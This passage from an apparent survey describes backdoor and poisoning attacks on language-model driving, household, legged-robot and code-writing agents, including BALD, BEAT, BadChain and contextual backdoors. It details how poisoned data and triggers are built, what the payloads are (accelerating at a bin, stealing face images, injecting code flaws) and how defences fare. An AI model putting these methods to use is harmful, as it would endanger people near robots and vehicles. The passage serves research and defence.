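- Without the trigger, the backdoored model should answer like the benign one: minimise E[ℒ(M′(d, q), M₀(d, q))].
- The trigger should make no difference to a benign model: minimise E[ℒ(M₀(d, q, t), M₀(d, q))].

The third objective rules out phrases that would confuse any model, because they would also cause odd decisions in clean systems and might lead someone to investigate.

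The attacks require different kinds of access once the victim is running the model. For word injection, the attacker needs access to the running system to insert a phrase into the model's input. For scenario manipulation, the attacker only needs to change the surroundings, for example by leaving a bin in the road. For knowledge injection, the attacker must be able to write to the agent's database and query its retrieval system, but does not need to know how that system works.

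### A rare phrase tied to false reasoning

One driving task is a choice between two highway lanes. The description gives the time to collision in each lane, and the right answer is the lane with the longer time.

To attack this task, Jiao and colleagues first asked a language model for a rare phrase that was loosely related to the context and did not change a clean model's answer. They tested candidates by putting a few poisoned worked examples in the prompt, which takes much less compute than retraining a model for every phrase. Some theoretical work treats in-context learning as an approximate form of fine-tuning, so a phrase that works in the prompt will probably work in training too.

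They then wrote the poisoned training examples. In each, the description attaches the phrase to the more dangerous lane, the reasoning treats the phrase as a rule that makes this lane the safe choice, and the decision follows from that reasoning. In one example, the decision is to take a lane with 1.2 seconds to collision, although the other lane has 4.2 seconds. They then fine-tuned the models on the poisoned and clean examples together.

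The attacker puts the false step in the reasoning because the model generates its decision last, with that reasoning already in the context. Once the model has written that the dangerous lane is safe, choosing that lane is consistent with what it wrote. The false step also leaves evidence, since an operator who logs the reasoning will find the odd phrase there.

### A physical situation as the trigger

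To insert a trigger phrase, an attacker must be able to edit the input of a moving car's model, and anyone with that access can probably do worse things. Scenario manipulation doesn't require it because the trigger is a situation. In the street-driving version, the trigger is a grey trash bin in the vehicle's path, and the model responds by accelerating. Jiao and colleagues built the training data in five steps.

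1. They defined the scene in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenarios, and sampled 42 versions of it in the driving simulator CARLA.
2. They had GPT-4 turn the camera images into written descriptions and added a random speed and navigation instruction to each.
3. They had a language model rewrite the reasoning so that it ended in acceleration for a harmless-sounding reason, such as keeping traffic moving. Openly malicious training text can weaken a model's safety behaviour in general, which would make the tampering easier to notice.
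4. They added 21 boundary examples, which are near misses with a sensible decision. The bin has another colour, or a mailbox stands in its place.
5. They gave the reasoning in both kinds of example the same opening. It states the situation, compares it with an invented rule about grey bins and declares whether the rule applies. The rest of the reasoning then follows one of two templates.

The boundary examples serve the same purpose as the clean counterfactuals in the Kerkoporta data. All the poisoned scenes have an object in the road, so without these near misses a model could just as easily learn to accelerate at any obstacle. The shared opening also helps because the model must first state whether the rule applies, and the later text depends on that statement.

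Jiao and colleagues tested these choices on GPT-3.5. Without the rewriting, the boundary examples or the contrasting reasoning, the attack succeeded in 94% of triggered scenes, but the false alarm rate was 96%, so the model had evidently not learned to distinguish the grey bin from other objects. With all three, false alarms fell to 12% and attack success to 78%, while accuracy on ordinary scenes went from 66% to 64%. Adding boundary examples without the contrasting reasoning suppressed both the false alarms and the attack. The attacker can also adjust the balance by changing the share of target scenes in the mixture, since a larger share raises both attack success and false alarms.

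The experiments supplied the trigger, a grey bin, largely as text. To test the attack, the researchers had a language model insert a sentence about the bin into existing scene descriptions. For training, they told GPT-4 to mention the bin when describing simulated scenes, even if it wasn't visible. The backdoored model therefore received the trigger in much the same words every time. In a real car, the perception software might call the bin a container, get its colour wrong at dusk or miss it altogether. The experiments don't show how often the backdoor would still fire under those conditions.

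### Correct knowledge that carries a trigger

Some driving agents use retrieval-augmented generation to look up records of similar situations before they decide what to do. Knowledge injection is an attack on these agents that uses two triggers. A scene that matches the attacker's record causes the system to retrieve that record, and a rare phrase in the record then activates the backdoor in the model. Neither the driver's request nor the scene contains the phrase.

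The attacker trains the model much as for word injection, but puts the phrase in the retrieved example instead of the question. The model doesn't learn any particular scene, so the attacker can write a new record to target a new scene long after releasing the model.

BALD's poisoned record contains an accurate description of a traffic situation, sound reasoning about it and the right action. Its only odd feature is the trigger phrase. Earlier attacks on retrieval planted falsehoods. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* describes one of them, PoisonedRAG, in which the planted text leads the model to name the wrong person as head of a company. The survey also describes a defence, TrustRAG, that relies partly on contradictions between the retrieved text and what the model already knows. This check would find no contradictions in BALD's record. However, BALD's attack works only if the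 victim uses both the poisoned record and the backdoored model, whereas AgentPoison, also from 2024, poisons the database of an agent with an unmodified model.

### Success rates in driving

Jiao and colleagues ran the driving tests on HighwayEnv, a simple highway simulator, and on descriptions of recorded street scenes from the nuScenes dataset. The first three numeric columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the false alarm rate of the scenario attack on boundary scenes.

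| Model and test | Word injection | Scenario manipulation | Knowledge injection | Scenario false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HighwayEnv | 100.0% | 95.1% | 100.0% | 13.1% |
| LLaMA2, HighwayEnv | 100.0% | 74.2% | 96.8% | 22.6% |
| PaLM2, HighwayEnv | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 42.0% |
| GPT-3.5, nuScenes | 100.0% | 78.0% | 35.5% | 12.0% |
| LLaMA2, nuScenes | 100.0% | 86.0% | 35.5% | 16.0% |
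| PaLM2, nuScenes | 100.0% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 2.0% |

Word injection succeeded in every test, while BadChain, which only puts poisoned examples in the prompt, succeeded in 5.6 to 48.4% of tests on the same tasks. Jiao and colleagues give success rates "exceeding 65%" and up to 90% for the scenario attack in their abstract, but their results range from 36.0% to 100% and average 78.2%.

PaLM2 accounts for both ends of that range. On HighwayEnv it produced the payload in every triggered scene and in 42% of the near misses, while on nuScenes it did so in only 36% of triggered scenes and 2% of near misses. The model probably learned too broad a version of the trigger on HighwayEnv and too narrow a one on nuScenes.

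The scenario attack also damaged ordinary driving more than word injection did. After benign fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 chose the right lane in every HighwayEnv test, but with the scenario backdoor it did so in 78.0%. PaLM2 fell from 99.2% to 80.6%. Word injection changed accuracy by at most 4 points in either direction. A buyer who compared fine-tuned models on the highway task would have rejected most of those with a scenario backdoor.

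The samples are small. The nuScenes results rest on about 50 scenes, so a measured rate of 78% could reflect a true rate from roughly 65% to 88%, and the difference between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 may be chance. GPT-4 also supplied the decisions treated as correct for the street scenes. When three people checked ten of them, GPT-4 agreed with the majority about 90% of the time. The researchers made the triggered and near-miss test scenes from street scenes also used as benign training data, which may have made the test easier than one on new streets.

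### Retrieval rate times activation rate

The knowledge attack's 35.5% on nuScenes is the product of two rates. For this test, the database held 28 records, of which 3 were poisoned. The retrieval system converted each description into a vector and fetched the record most similar to the current scene. It fetched a poisoned record in 11 of 31 test scenes, and the model produced the payload in all 11:

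attack success = retrieval rate × activation rate = 11/31 × 11/11 = 35.5% × 100% = 35.5%.

All three models have the same overall figure because retrieval doesn't depend on the language model. The activation rate measures the backdoor itself, and here it matches the rate for word injection, although 11 successes out of 11 are compatible with a true rate of about 72%.

The retrieval rate depends on how distinctive the scene is. On nuScenes, the target scene contained an ordinary grey trash bin. A street description also mentions weather, buildings, lane markings and other cars, so one bin has little effect on which record is most similar. In HighwayEnv, the target was a particular make and colour of car with its hazard lights on, and overall success was 95 to 100%. An attacker who wants reliable retrieval must therefore pick an unusual scene, which rarely occurs unless somebody stages it.

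Because the attack's success rate is the product of these two rates, a defender can halve it by halving either one. A larger database would probably lower the retrieval rate, because the three poisoned records would be mixed with thousands of benign ones instead of 25. Deleting records with strange phrases would also lower it.

### A knife on the bed

The household tests used VirtualHome, a simulated home in which GPT-3.5 writes a short program for each chore. The payload is to fetch a knife and put it on the bed. Word injection and knowledge injection succeeded in every test, and scenario manipulation succeeded in 85%. The agent with the word backdoor completed only 47% of its chores, compared with 40% for the benignly fine-tuned agent. The payload is easier than the chores because it requires the same few commands each time.

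The scenario trigger was any task involving the kitchen, a poor choice for an attacker. Six of the ten standard test chores take place there, so the robot would put a knife on the bed on its first day and the owner would find it. Because of this overlap, Jiao and colleagues had to write a separate set of 19 kitchen-free chores to measure the scenario model's ordinary performance, and its scores are not comparable with the other models' scores.

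### The dose and the defences

Word injection needed a poisoning rate of only 7.5% to succeed nearly 100% of the time in GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2. Jiao and colleagues don't give the number of examples behind this rate, but their nuScenes training set had about 50 benign scenes, and 7.5% of that would be about four examples. If so, a word trigger with a fixed wrong action is among the backdoors that need the fewest poisoned examples, far fewer than the 750 conversations SilentCall needed. The scenario attack used 42 target examples and 21 boundary examples, and the researchers did not look for the minimum number that would work.

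The ONION defence uses a small language model to score how much more natural a text becomes without each word, then deletes the words with the highest scores. On the street scenes, deleting one word had no effect on word injection, possibly because the rest of the trigger phrase stayed in place. Deleting five words lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 80%, and deleting ten lowered it to 24%.

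Deleting ten words with ONION only reduced the scenario attack's success rate from 78% to 76%, because a trash bin is a normal thing to find in a street description. The filter also deleted useful words, which lowered accuracy from 74% to 64% in the model with the trigger-word backdoor. Each decision took about eight times as long, which alone would be a serious problem in a car.

The researchers also tried to defend against knowledge injection by adding benign examples to the same prompt as the poisoned record, but the effect depended on the model. With two benign examples, PaLM2 mostly followed normal reasoning. GPT-3.5 still produced the payload almost every time, even with ten.

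Three other defenses changed the training, and all were tested against word injection on HighwayEnv. Adding random words to the training data had no effect. Fine-tuning the finished model on a small clean dataset reduced attack success from 100% to 58%. Fine-tuning it on triggered inputs with correct answers removed the backdoor, but a defender can only do this after discovering the trigger.

The boundary examples teach the model to brake for a blue bin and accelerate at a grey one, a distinction no sensible driver would make. Another test, which Jiao and colleagues did not try, would be to change irrelevant details such as colours in thousands of descriptions and look for decisions that flip. The tester wouldn't need to know the trigger, as long as it appeared somewhere among the variations. A conventional collision check between the model and the accelerator would also block this particular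 payload, whatever the trigger.

### Text, pictures and positions in newer robot models

BALD's ranking of trigger words above scenarios holds only partly for the models of 2025 and 2026, many of which process camera images directly. Vision-language-action models turn images and an instruction into robot arm movements without producing a written description in between.

*AttackVLA* (2025) contains the most direct comparison of text and visual triggers. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, a text trigger succeeded in 66.68% of tests on average and a visual trigger in 46.21%. The order is the same as in BALD, but the text trigger still failed in about a third of tests. A trigger that combined text and image reached 58.40%, less than text alone, apparently because the two signals interfered during training.

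*State Backdoor* (2026) uses the starting position of the robot's arm as the trigger and reports over 90% attack success on five vision-language-action models and five real-world tasks, without loss of ordinary performance. A search algorithm finds positions that deviate as little as possible from normal but still activate the backdoor. *FlowHijack* (2026) observes that vision-language-action models rely mostly on vision and react weakly to subtle changes in the text. It therefore uses the state of an object or something in the background as the trigger, such as a potted plant or a person wearing a watch.

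These results may reflect that triggers work better when they appear more consistently in the model's input. A rare phrase is identical every time. An arm's starting position presumably reaches the model as a few exact numbers, which are just as easy to recognise. A bin or a vase looks different from every angle. BALD's scenario trigger was in between, since its wording varied but it never passed through a camera. FlowHijack's observation concerns subtle changes to the text, so it doesn't contradict a comparison in which a conspicuous phrase works best.

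### Household agents that recognise an object

*BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to BALD's scenario attack. It uses the same threat model but targets household agents that see their surroundings. In the OmniGibson simulator, the trigger is the sight of a knife, and the payload is to put the knife on the sofa. In the ALFRED simulator, the trigger is a vase, which the agent drops on the floor. Successful attacks required the model to follow the attacker's plan for nine steps on average.

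Training has two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on successful chores and on recordings in which the agent switches to the attacker's plan as soon as the object comes into view. The second, contrastive trigger learning, works on pairs. The researchers removed the object from the scene and replayed the agent's earlier actions, which gave them two pictures with the same history that differ only in the object. The training then favours the harmful action a⁺ over the normal action a⁻ for the picture with the object, and the reverse for the other picture, by minimising

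ℒ = −log σ(β log[π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)] − β log[π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)]) − α log π(a⁺)/|a⁺|.

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an action, π₀ is the probability that the first-stage model gives to it, and a⁺ is the action the attacker wants for each picture. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the model should separate the two actions. The first term falls as the model shifts from a⁻ towards a⁺. The second term, weighted by α and divided by the length of the action text, keeps the probability of a⁺ itself high so that the model keeps its ability to act.

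| Model and simulator | Attack success, first stage only | Attack success, both stages | Untriggered activation, first stage only | Untriggered activation, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, OmniGibson | 47.6% | 77.9% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ALFRED | 40.2% | 59.2% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3-8B, OmniGibson | 46.5% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3-8B, ALFRED | 69.0% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 0.0% |

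The pairs serve the same purpose as BALD's boundary examples. In BALD, the boundary examples and their companion measures lowered attack success by 16 points, whereas contrastive training both raised attack success and eliminated untriggered activation. It also restored the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. Qwen2-VL completed 32% of its ALFRED chores after benign fine-tuning, 17% after the first poisoned stage and 34% after both stages.

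Zhan and colleagues measured the zeros in the last column in scenes without the trigger object, not in scenes with a similar one, so the zeros are not false alarm rates. Training on paired scenes with and without a knife teaches the model to look for a knife, but it doesn't establish how the model reacts to scissors. The attacker benefits if the backdoor also works when the trigger object looks somewhat different or appears in a new place. The backdoor fired when only part of the vase was visible and when several different vases were in view. It also fired in 92.3% of tests with the knife in unfamiliar places such as bathrooms and gardens.

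The success rates, 59 to 81%, are similar to those of BALD's scenario attack but not directly comparable, because they also depend on whether the agent could spot the trigger object and carry out the attacker's plan. In OmniGibson, an agent could recognise the knife, start the plan and then fail to grasp the knife. The simulator also drew labelled boxes around objects, which made them easier to recognise. ALFRED had no boxes, and in most failures there the agent never started the attack, often because the vase was small or partly hidden.

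GPT-4o was harder to poison. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not offer the second stage for images, and after the ordinary first stage the attack never worked, even with equal numbers of poisoned and benign examples. Zhan and colleagues attributed this to the model's safety training. After they trained it further on a mixture with many examples of the moments when the trigger first appears, the attack succeeded in 32.4% of OmniGibson tests and 55.8% of ALFRED tests. The backdoor also activated without the trigger at rates of 10.0% and 19.5%, so both attacks would have been fairly easy to notice.

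Telling Qwen2-VL not to do anything harmful reduced attack success only from 77.9% to 64.7%. Clustering the model's internal activations to separate harmful from normal actions flagged 45% of the harmful ones but also 35% of the normal ones, too many false positives to be useful. Continued fine-tuning on benign chores reduced attack success to 0% after a small number of steps, compared with the 58% that remained in BALD's highway test. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a backdoor which depends on subtle visual cues is easy to overwrite, but note that many users can't afford to retrain such a model.

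### Rough ground and near misses

*StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) describes a backdoor activated through a robot's foot sensors, so the trigger does not need to be visible to a camera. A planner based on Qwen3-VL directs a simulated four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1. When the robot walks over a patch of small stones or low spikes, its foot sensors record an unusual pattern of pressure, and the backdoored planner starts choosing destinations next to a blue cylinder that represents a person.

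A walking robot's sensors are noisy, and stopping abruptly, brushing against a wall or bumping into an object can produce readings similar to those from crossing the patch. The researchers therefore collected 1,311 of these near misses and labelled them with harmless destinations. They also collected 1,251 clean samples and only 124 genuine crossings. For training, they used fewer near misses and clean samples and included each crossing six times, so 744 of the 2,444 examples (30%) were poisoned.

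The planner chose the attacker's destination in 61 of 80 crossings (76.25%), 6 of 80 near misses (7.5%) and 1 of 80 clean cases. The success rate is close to BALD's average for scenarios, and the false alarm rate is lower than in most of BALD's tests. But Zhang and colleagues used all 124 crossings in the collected data for training and don't explain where the 80 test crossings came from. If the two sets overlap, the 76.25% is too high.

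The test also scored single decisions rather than whole walks. Zhang and colleagues argue that success over a full crossing could be higher, since the planner gets several readings and can react to any of them. More readings would also mean more chances to set off the backdoor by mistake. If each bump had an independent 7.5% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one of ten bumps would set it off is 1 − 0.925¹⁰, or about 54%. In practice, successive readings are related, so the single-decision rates don't directly give either the success rate or the false-trigger rate for a whole walk. In some simulated walks the robot turned towards the cylinder after crossing the patch, but the researchers present these as demonstrations and give no success rate.

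### Triggers in driving images

Driving research has also moved from written scenes to images, and the payloads have become more varied. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the trigger is a reflection in the camera image, and the payload is an extremely long answer. The attacked models, including Qwen2-VL, may still reach the right decision, but too late for it to be useful. A monitor that only checks whether decisions are correct would miss this attack, but a simple limit on answer length would do much to prevent it.

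*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a video world model, which predicts the next few seconds of the road for a separate driving module. In the poisoned clips, the opening frames show a delivery rider in yellow, but the target video shows the road without him. The model learns to predict a clear road whenever such a rider appears, and the driving module plans its path from that prediction. The attacker doesn't alter the driving module, so inspecting it alone would not reveal the backdoor.

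Like BALD's knowledge injection, other attacks require several conditions at once. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti in the scene with text in more than one language, and tests the attack on two sizes of DriveVLM, a model that answers questions about traffic. It measures unwanted activation on clean inputs, but not on near misses such as harmless graffiti. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes robot backdoors that need matching cues in the image and the instruction, and adds wording that suppresses the payload even when both cues are present. A tester would therefore see normal behaviour if they found only the visual cue, or if they had both cues but used the suppressing wording.

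Most of these attacks have been tested only in simulators, but some have been tested on physical machines. *State Backdoor* includes real-world tasks, and *FlowHijack* includes demonstrations on a real Franka arm. *TrapVLA* (2026) tested text triggers on a six-jointed ROKAE arm that picks up an eggplant or a cup and sets it down elsewhere. One trigger makes the gripper close before it reaches the object, and another makes it open before it reaches the target, both of which would look like ordinary robot errors to an onlooker.

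## Poisoned examples that make a model write faulty robot programs

In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made a robot misbehave on cue without changing any model weights, though an attacker usually has to train a model to do this. They poisoned some of the examples that show a model how to turn instructions into robot programs. The model imitates the examples and writes programs with a hidden defect.

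### Poisoned reasoning steps

The idea builds on an earlier attack on reasoning. A prompt for a hard question often includes a few worked examples, each with a question q, the steps of the solution x₁ to xₘ, and the answer a. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, replaced some of these examples with poisoned versions:

[q, x₁, …, xₘ, a] → [q + t, x₁, …, xₘ, x\*, ã]

Here t is the trigger, x\* is one extra reasoning step, and ã is the wrong answer it leads to. In the arithmetic tasks, the extra step multiplied the correct result by 2.1. When a new question contains the trigger, the model solves it normally and then adds the same step.

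Over six reasoning tasks, the average attack success rate was 76.6% for Llama2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. A simpler attack that only added the trigger and changed the answer never exceeded 18.3%. The model can't learn from a wrong answer alone how to treat a new question, but it can apply the extra step as a rule. These rates count an attack as successful even if the model doesn't reach the attacker's exact answer, which it can do only by solving the problem first. On competition mathematics, one version of the attack succeeded on GPT-4 in 95.3% of tests but produced the exact answer in only 47.7%.

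Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to the attack, but their evidence from four models is weak. GPT-4 was the most accurate model and the easiest to attack, but PaLM2 was slightly easier to attack than GPT-3.5 despite solving fewer problems. The attack barely affected GPT-4's accuracy on clean questions, while Llama2's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from about 34% to between 19% and 24%. Jiao and colleagues had much less success with this method in their driving tests.

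### From a word in the request to a robot's action

Liu and colleagues attacked agents that work through code. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, and a language model writes a short program that calls ready-made functions for moving, grasping or finding objects. The prompt contains about eight examples of instructions and matching programs. The attack then works in four steps:

1. The user's request contains a trigger word that is common in this kind of task, such as an adverb meaning "slowly" in an instruction to a car.
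2. The model follows the pattern in the poisoned examples and includes a call to a function that the attacker supplied. The rest of the program is correct.
3. When the robot runs the program, the function checks the camera image for a certain object.
4. If the object is there, the function releases the payload. Otherwise it does what its name suggests.

In one driving example, the function has the name of an ordinary command for slowing down, and it normally slows the car. But if the camera detects a dog, the function steers the car towards the dog and accelerates.

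The attack can work even when the trigger word differs from those in the poisoned examples. In tests on a small robot vehicle, it succeeded 90 to 100% of the time with the three trigger words used in the examples. It succeeded 75% and 85% of the time with two related words that were not in the examples, and 83% of the time on average with misspellings or similar-looking words.

Different versions of the object can also trigger the attack, because an ordinary image detector recognises the object by category. With kites as the trigger, the attack had an average success rate of 86.9% across five different pictures of kites. Zhan and colleagues had to train their household agents to recognise a trigger object from different viewpoints and in different light, whereas this attack relies on the robot's own vision software to do so.

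### Why two conditions are hard to test

The payload requires both the word and the object. In the ideal case for the attacker, the four combinations look like this:

| | Object absent | Object present |
|---|---|---|
| **Word absent** | Clean program, normal behaviour | Clean program, the robot ignores the object |
| **Word present** | Program calls the attacker's function, normal behaviour | Program calls the attacker's function, which releases the payload |

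A tester will see nothing wrong after trying thousands of different requests in a room without the object, or after showing the robot thousands of objects without using the word. Suppose one request in 50 contains the word and the object is in view in one run out of 1,000. If the two are independent, the payload appears about once in 50,000 runs, and a tester would need about 150,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The attacker, however, can put the object in the robot's path.

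GPT-3.5-turbo, the main model in the study, called the attacker's function in 6.7 to 10.9% of programs even when the request did not contain the trigger word. A tester who happened to have the right object in view could therefore expect to see the payload within 10 to 15 requests without using the word. The object condition is stricter than the word condition because ordinary code checks whether the object is present.

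The bottom left cell of the table also suggests a way to search for the backdoor without knowing the object. A tester could generate programs for pairs of requests that differ in one word and look for a function call that appears in only one of the two programs. Liu and colleagues did not try this. Finding such a call wouldn't prove that the function is malicious, but it would show the tester which function to read.

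### One model judges and another revises

Poisoned examples written by hand did not work well enough, so Liu and colleagues used other language models to improve them. They started with a pool of 100 examples, half of them poisoned. In each round, the target model received eight examples and wrote a program for a new request. A second model judged the program, and a third revised the wording of the instructions in the examples, explaining step by step which words seemed unnatural and why a change should help. It left the example programs alone. The judge's own instructions also went through revision. The process ran for 20 rounds and follows a formula from generative adversarial networks, in which two systems improve by competing:

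min over P_G, max over P_D: E[log D(P_D, x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(P_D, x, F(P_G, x)))]

Here x is a request, y is the matching program from the pool, F is the target model, P_G is the prompt with the examples, and P_D is the judge's instructions. D is the judge's estimate that a program came from the pool. Revising P_D makes the judge better at telling the pool's programs from the target model's, while revising P_G makes the two sets of programs harder to tell apart. The pool contains both clean and poisoned programs, so a model that matches it well has learned to include the defect when the word is present and leave it out otherwise.

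On one visual reasoning task, the full method had a success rate of 90.5%. The rate was 78.4% without the step-by-step explanations, and 24.8% with the explanations but without the competition. Eight examples drawn at random from the original pool had a success rate of 20.6%.

### Five kinds of defect

The attacker's function determines the payload. Liu and colleagues built five kinds:

- **Harmful behaviour.** The robot does something dangerous or destructive, such as driving into an obstacle.
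- **Loss of availability.** A needless task runs in the background and slows the agent down. Generating an unwanted image made an image-editing agent four times slower, at 12.3 seconds instead of 3.1.
- **Shutdown.** The function switches off the motor, and later commands have no effect. This worked in 82% of tests on the small vehicle.
- **Biased content.** Asked to colour the important people in a photograph, the agent coloured only the white people. This worked in 8 of 10 tests.
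- **Theft of private data.** When the camera detects a face, the function sends the image to the attacker. This worked in 90% of tests.

A robot that works among people often sees faces, so a face trigger would make the data theft frequent. The theft might still go unnoticed because the robot continues its task.

### Results in simulation

The main experiments used harmful behaviour or wrong output as the payload. For ProgPrompt, an agent that plans household chores in the VirtualHome simulator, the trigger words were three common household verbs, the object was a blue phone, and the payload was to throw the phone away. VoxPoser controls a robot arm, which the payload directs to the wrong object. Visual Programming answers questions about images or edits them, and the payload changes its answer to "dog" or applies the edit to a dog in the picture. Each test poisoned half the examples in the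 prompt, usually 4 of 8.

| Agent and task | Attack success | Attacker's function called without the word | Clean performance, before and after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt, chores | 82.5% | 7.5% | 18% → 16% |
| VoxPoser, robot arm | 83.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% → 63.3% |
| Visual Programming, image pairs | 90.5% | 9.5% | 62.4% → 61.9% |
| Visual Programming, questions | 86.6% | 7.1% | 50.5% → 48.8% |
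| Visual Programming, image editing | 87.0% | 10.9% | 66.4% → 63.0% |
| Visual Programming, object tagging | 92.5% | 9.4% | 77.6% → 76.8% |

Performance on clean inputs fell by less than 4 points in every case, but some of the agents were already weak before the attack. The household agent had completed only 18% of its chores.

An older method, ICLAttack, activated far more often without the trigger word. On the image pairs, it succeeded in 67.2% of triggered tests, but the model also called the attacker's function in 56.0% of programs without the word. The model had mostly learned to call the function regardless of the request. Liu's attack has the same problem when the prompt contains too many poisoned examples. Gemini had the highest success rate on this task, 94.3%, but also called the function in 19.0% of programs without the word. Newer models have replaced that version of Gemini.

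### A small vehicle and a full-sized one

The team then tested the attack on a JetBot, a small robot vehicle, in an indoor model of a road. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the driving programs from 12 examples, 6 of them poisoned. The object was a picture of a dog with a helmet, placed beside the lane. The vehicle's three tasks were to keep to its lane, avoid a vehicle in front and park. The researchers ran each task 20 times with the picture and 20 times without it. With the picture, the attack succeeded in 100%, 90% and 95% of runs, respectively. Without it, the vehicle failed in 20 to 25% of runs. Most of these failures were probably ordinary errors, because the vehicle failed about as often when the request also lacked the trigger word.

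The last test used a full-sized vehicle with a beta version of a commercial self-driving system on a closed road. The team connected GPT-3.5-turbo to the vehicle's controls. The instruction was to drive slowly and stop behind a cardboard box. With an A4-sized picture of the dog near the road, the vehicle hit the box in 8 of 10 runs. Without the picture, it stopped in all 10. In the two runs where the attack failed, the camera had not recognised the picture because of the distance and angle. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to brake, but only in the last half second.

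A result of 8 out of 10 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 44% to 97%. Every request in the main vehicle tests contained the trigger word, so these tests show that the object matters but don't measure how often the vehicle would crash if the object were present and the word absent.

### Countermeasures

Defenses applied to the prompt did little to stop the attack. ONION, a filter that looks for unnatural words, flagged only 2 of 20 poisoned requests because the trigger words are normal for the task. When users added eight clean examples, attack success fell from 95.2% to 80.6%. A retrieval system that picked the most relevant examples still filled 42% of the prompt with poisoned ones, and the attack succeeded in 87.6% of tests.

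Xiang and colleagues tried to break the pattern by shuffling the reasoning steps in the examples. For GPT-4 on grade-school arithmetic, this lowered attack success from 97.0% to 37.7% and accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words stopped the attack almost completely but reduced accuracy to 53.5%. Shuffled examples would be even less useful for robot programs because the order of commands matters.

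Liu and colleagues also gave 20 generated programs to five Python developers with three to five years of experience, and none of them noticed anything wrong. An automatic detector of Python backdoors caught 5%. When the developers could also read the code inside the functions, they identified 65% of the programs as defective, taking 15.4 minutes on average. The researchers consider such access often impractical. But thousands of generated programs can call the same malicious function, so a company would only have to read it once, before installing it.

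A better defense was a monitor that scores how risky the driving looks and stops the vehicle when the score exceeds a threshold. It reduced attack success on the JetBot from 95% to 25%, but also lowered ordinary performance by about 10 points. It can't detect a payload that only copies images.

### Who could alter the examples

Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infect an online model through its prompt, or download a model and publish an infected copy. But examples in one user's prompt don't affect other users, and a file of weights doesn't contain any examples. The poisoned examples must therefore be in something users share, such as a prompt template or an agent package.

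Xiang and colleagues mention that an attacker could supply the poisoned examples through a hired prompt-writing service or a compromised chatbot that intercepts the user's prompt. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, consider assistants that anyone can build on a commercial model by writing instructions for it. OpenAI's store has hosted over three million of them. *FDI* (2024) describes how an outsider can attack code generators that save users' feedback and later retrieve it as examples for other requests. The attacker works out which checks the system applies, then submits poisoned feedback. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of backdoors in reasoning, note that careful inspection of the examples limits these attacks.

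The robot attack also needs the malicious function, which the attacker delivers disguised as a routine software update. The language model controls only when the function is called. The need to install code is the weakest part of the threat model, because an attacker who can install code on a robot could put the same object check into a function that every program already uses, without poisoning any examples.

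Poisoned examples let the attacker affect each new program that the model writes, including programs for tasks the attacker never thought of. A single bad program, by contrast, is fixed, and its user can test or delete it. The malicious function also stays unused until a request contains the trigger word, which hides it from many tests. But Liu and colleagues did not compare their attack with a malicious function alone, so their experiments don't show how much the poisoned examples add.

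### Newer models that write code

The objection about installed functions doesn't apply when the flaw is in the generated code itself. *BadCodePrompt* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used poisoned examples to make GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro insert an unwanted code pattern. The attack's success rate on GPT-4 averaged 98.53% over two benchmarks, and the code still did what the user had asked for.

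Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3 between December 2025 and March 2026. They poisoned the written instructions of custom assistants, which can state a rule directly, so the model need not infer it from examples. The assistants declared triggered code safe in 92.7% of tests and put a phishing link into code comments in 94.5%. They wrote cross-site scripting flaws in 88.7% of triggered tests and SQL injection flaws in 57.5%. The researchers counted these flaws by searching for text patterns, so some might not be exploitable. With clean instructions, the same triggers produced these outputs in at most 7.5% of tests.

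Newer models can also inspect prompts. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 prompts from older attacks, it flagged those from *BadChain* 80% of the time and never flagged a clean one. Asking a deployed assistant whether it had a backdoor caught the same attack 60% of the time. The new poisoned instructions escaped an auditor model more often, in 60 to 100% of checks. However, the attackers had revised them against an auditor built on the target model, so a different auditor might do better. Producing the instructions cost between $0.41 and $23.21 in model fees. Users of a custom assistant generally can't read its instructions, so the platform has to audit them.

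## Poisoned memory and retrieval in agents whose models are unmodified

An attacker who can add records to an agent's memory or document store can influence the agent without changing its model or instructions. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked three agents this way, running on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA3, which newer models have replaced. Unlike BALD's knowledge injection, the attack doesn't need a backdoored model.

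### How a retriever picks records

Each record in such a store has a key, usually an earlier request, and a value, the solution to it. An encoder, which is a separate and much smaller neural network, turns every key into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a new request q arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector E(q) as well, and the retriever compares it with every key k by cosine similarity:

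cos(q, k) = E(q) · E(k) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(k)‖)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The records with the highest values go into the prompt, where the model treats them as worked examples.

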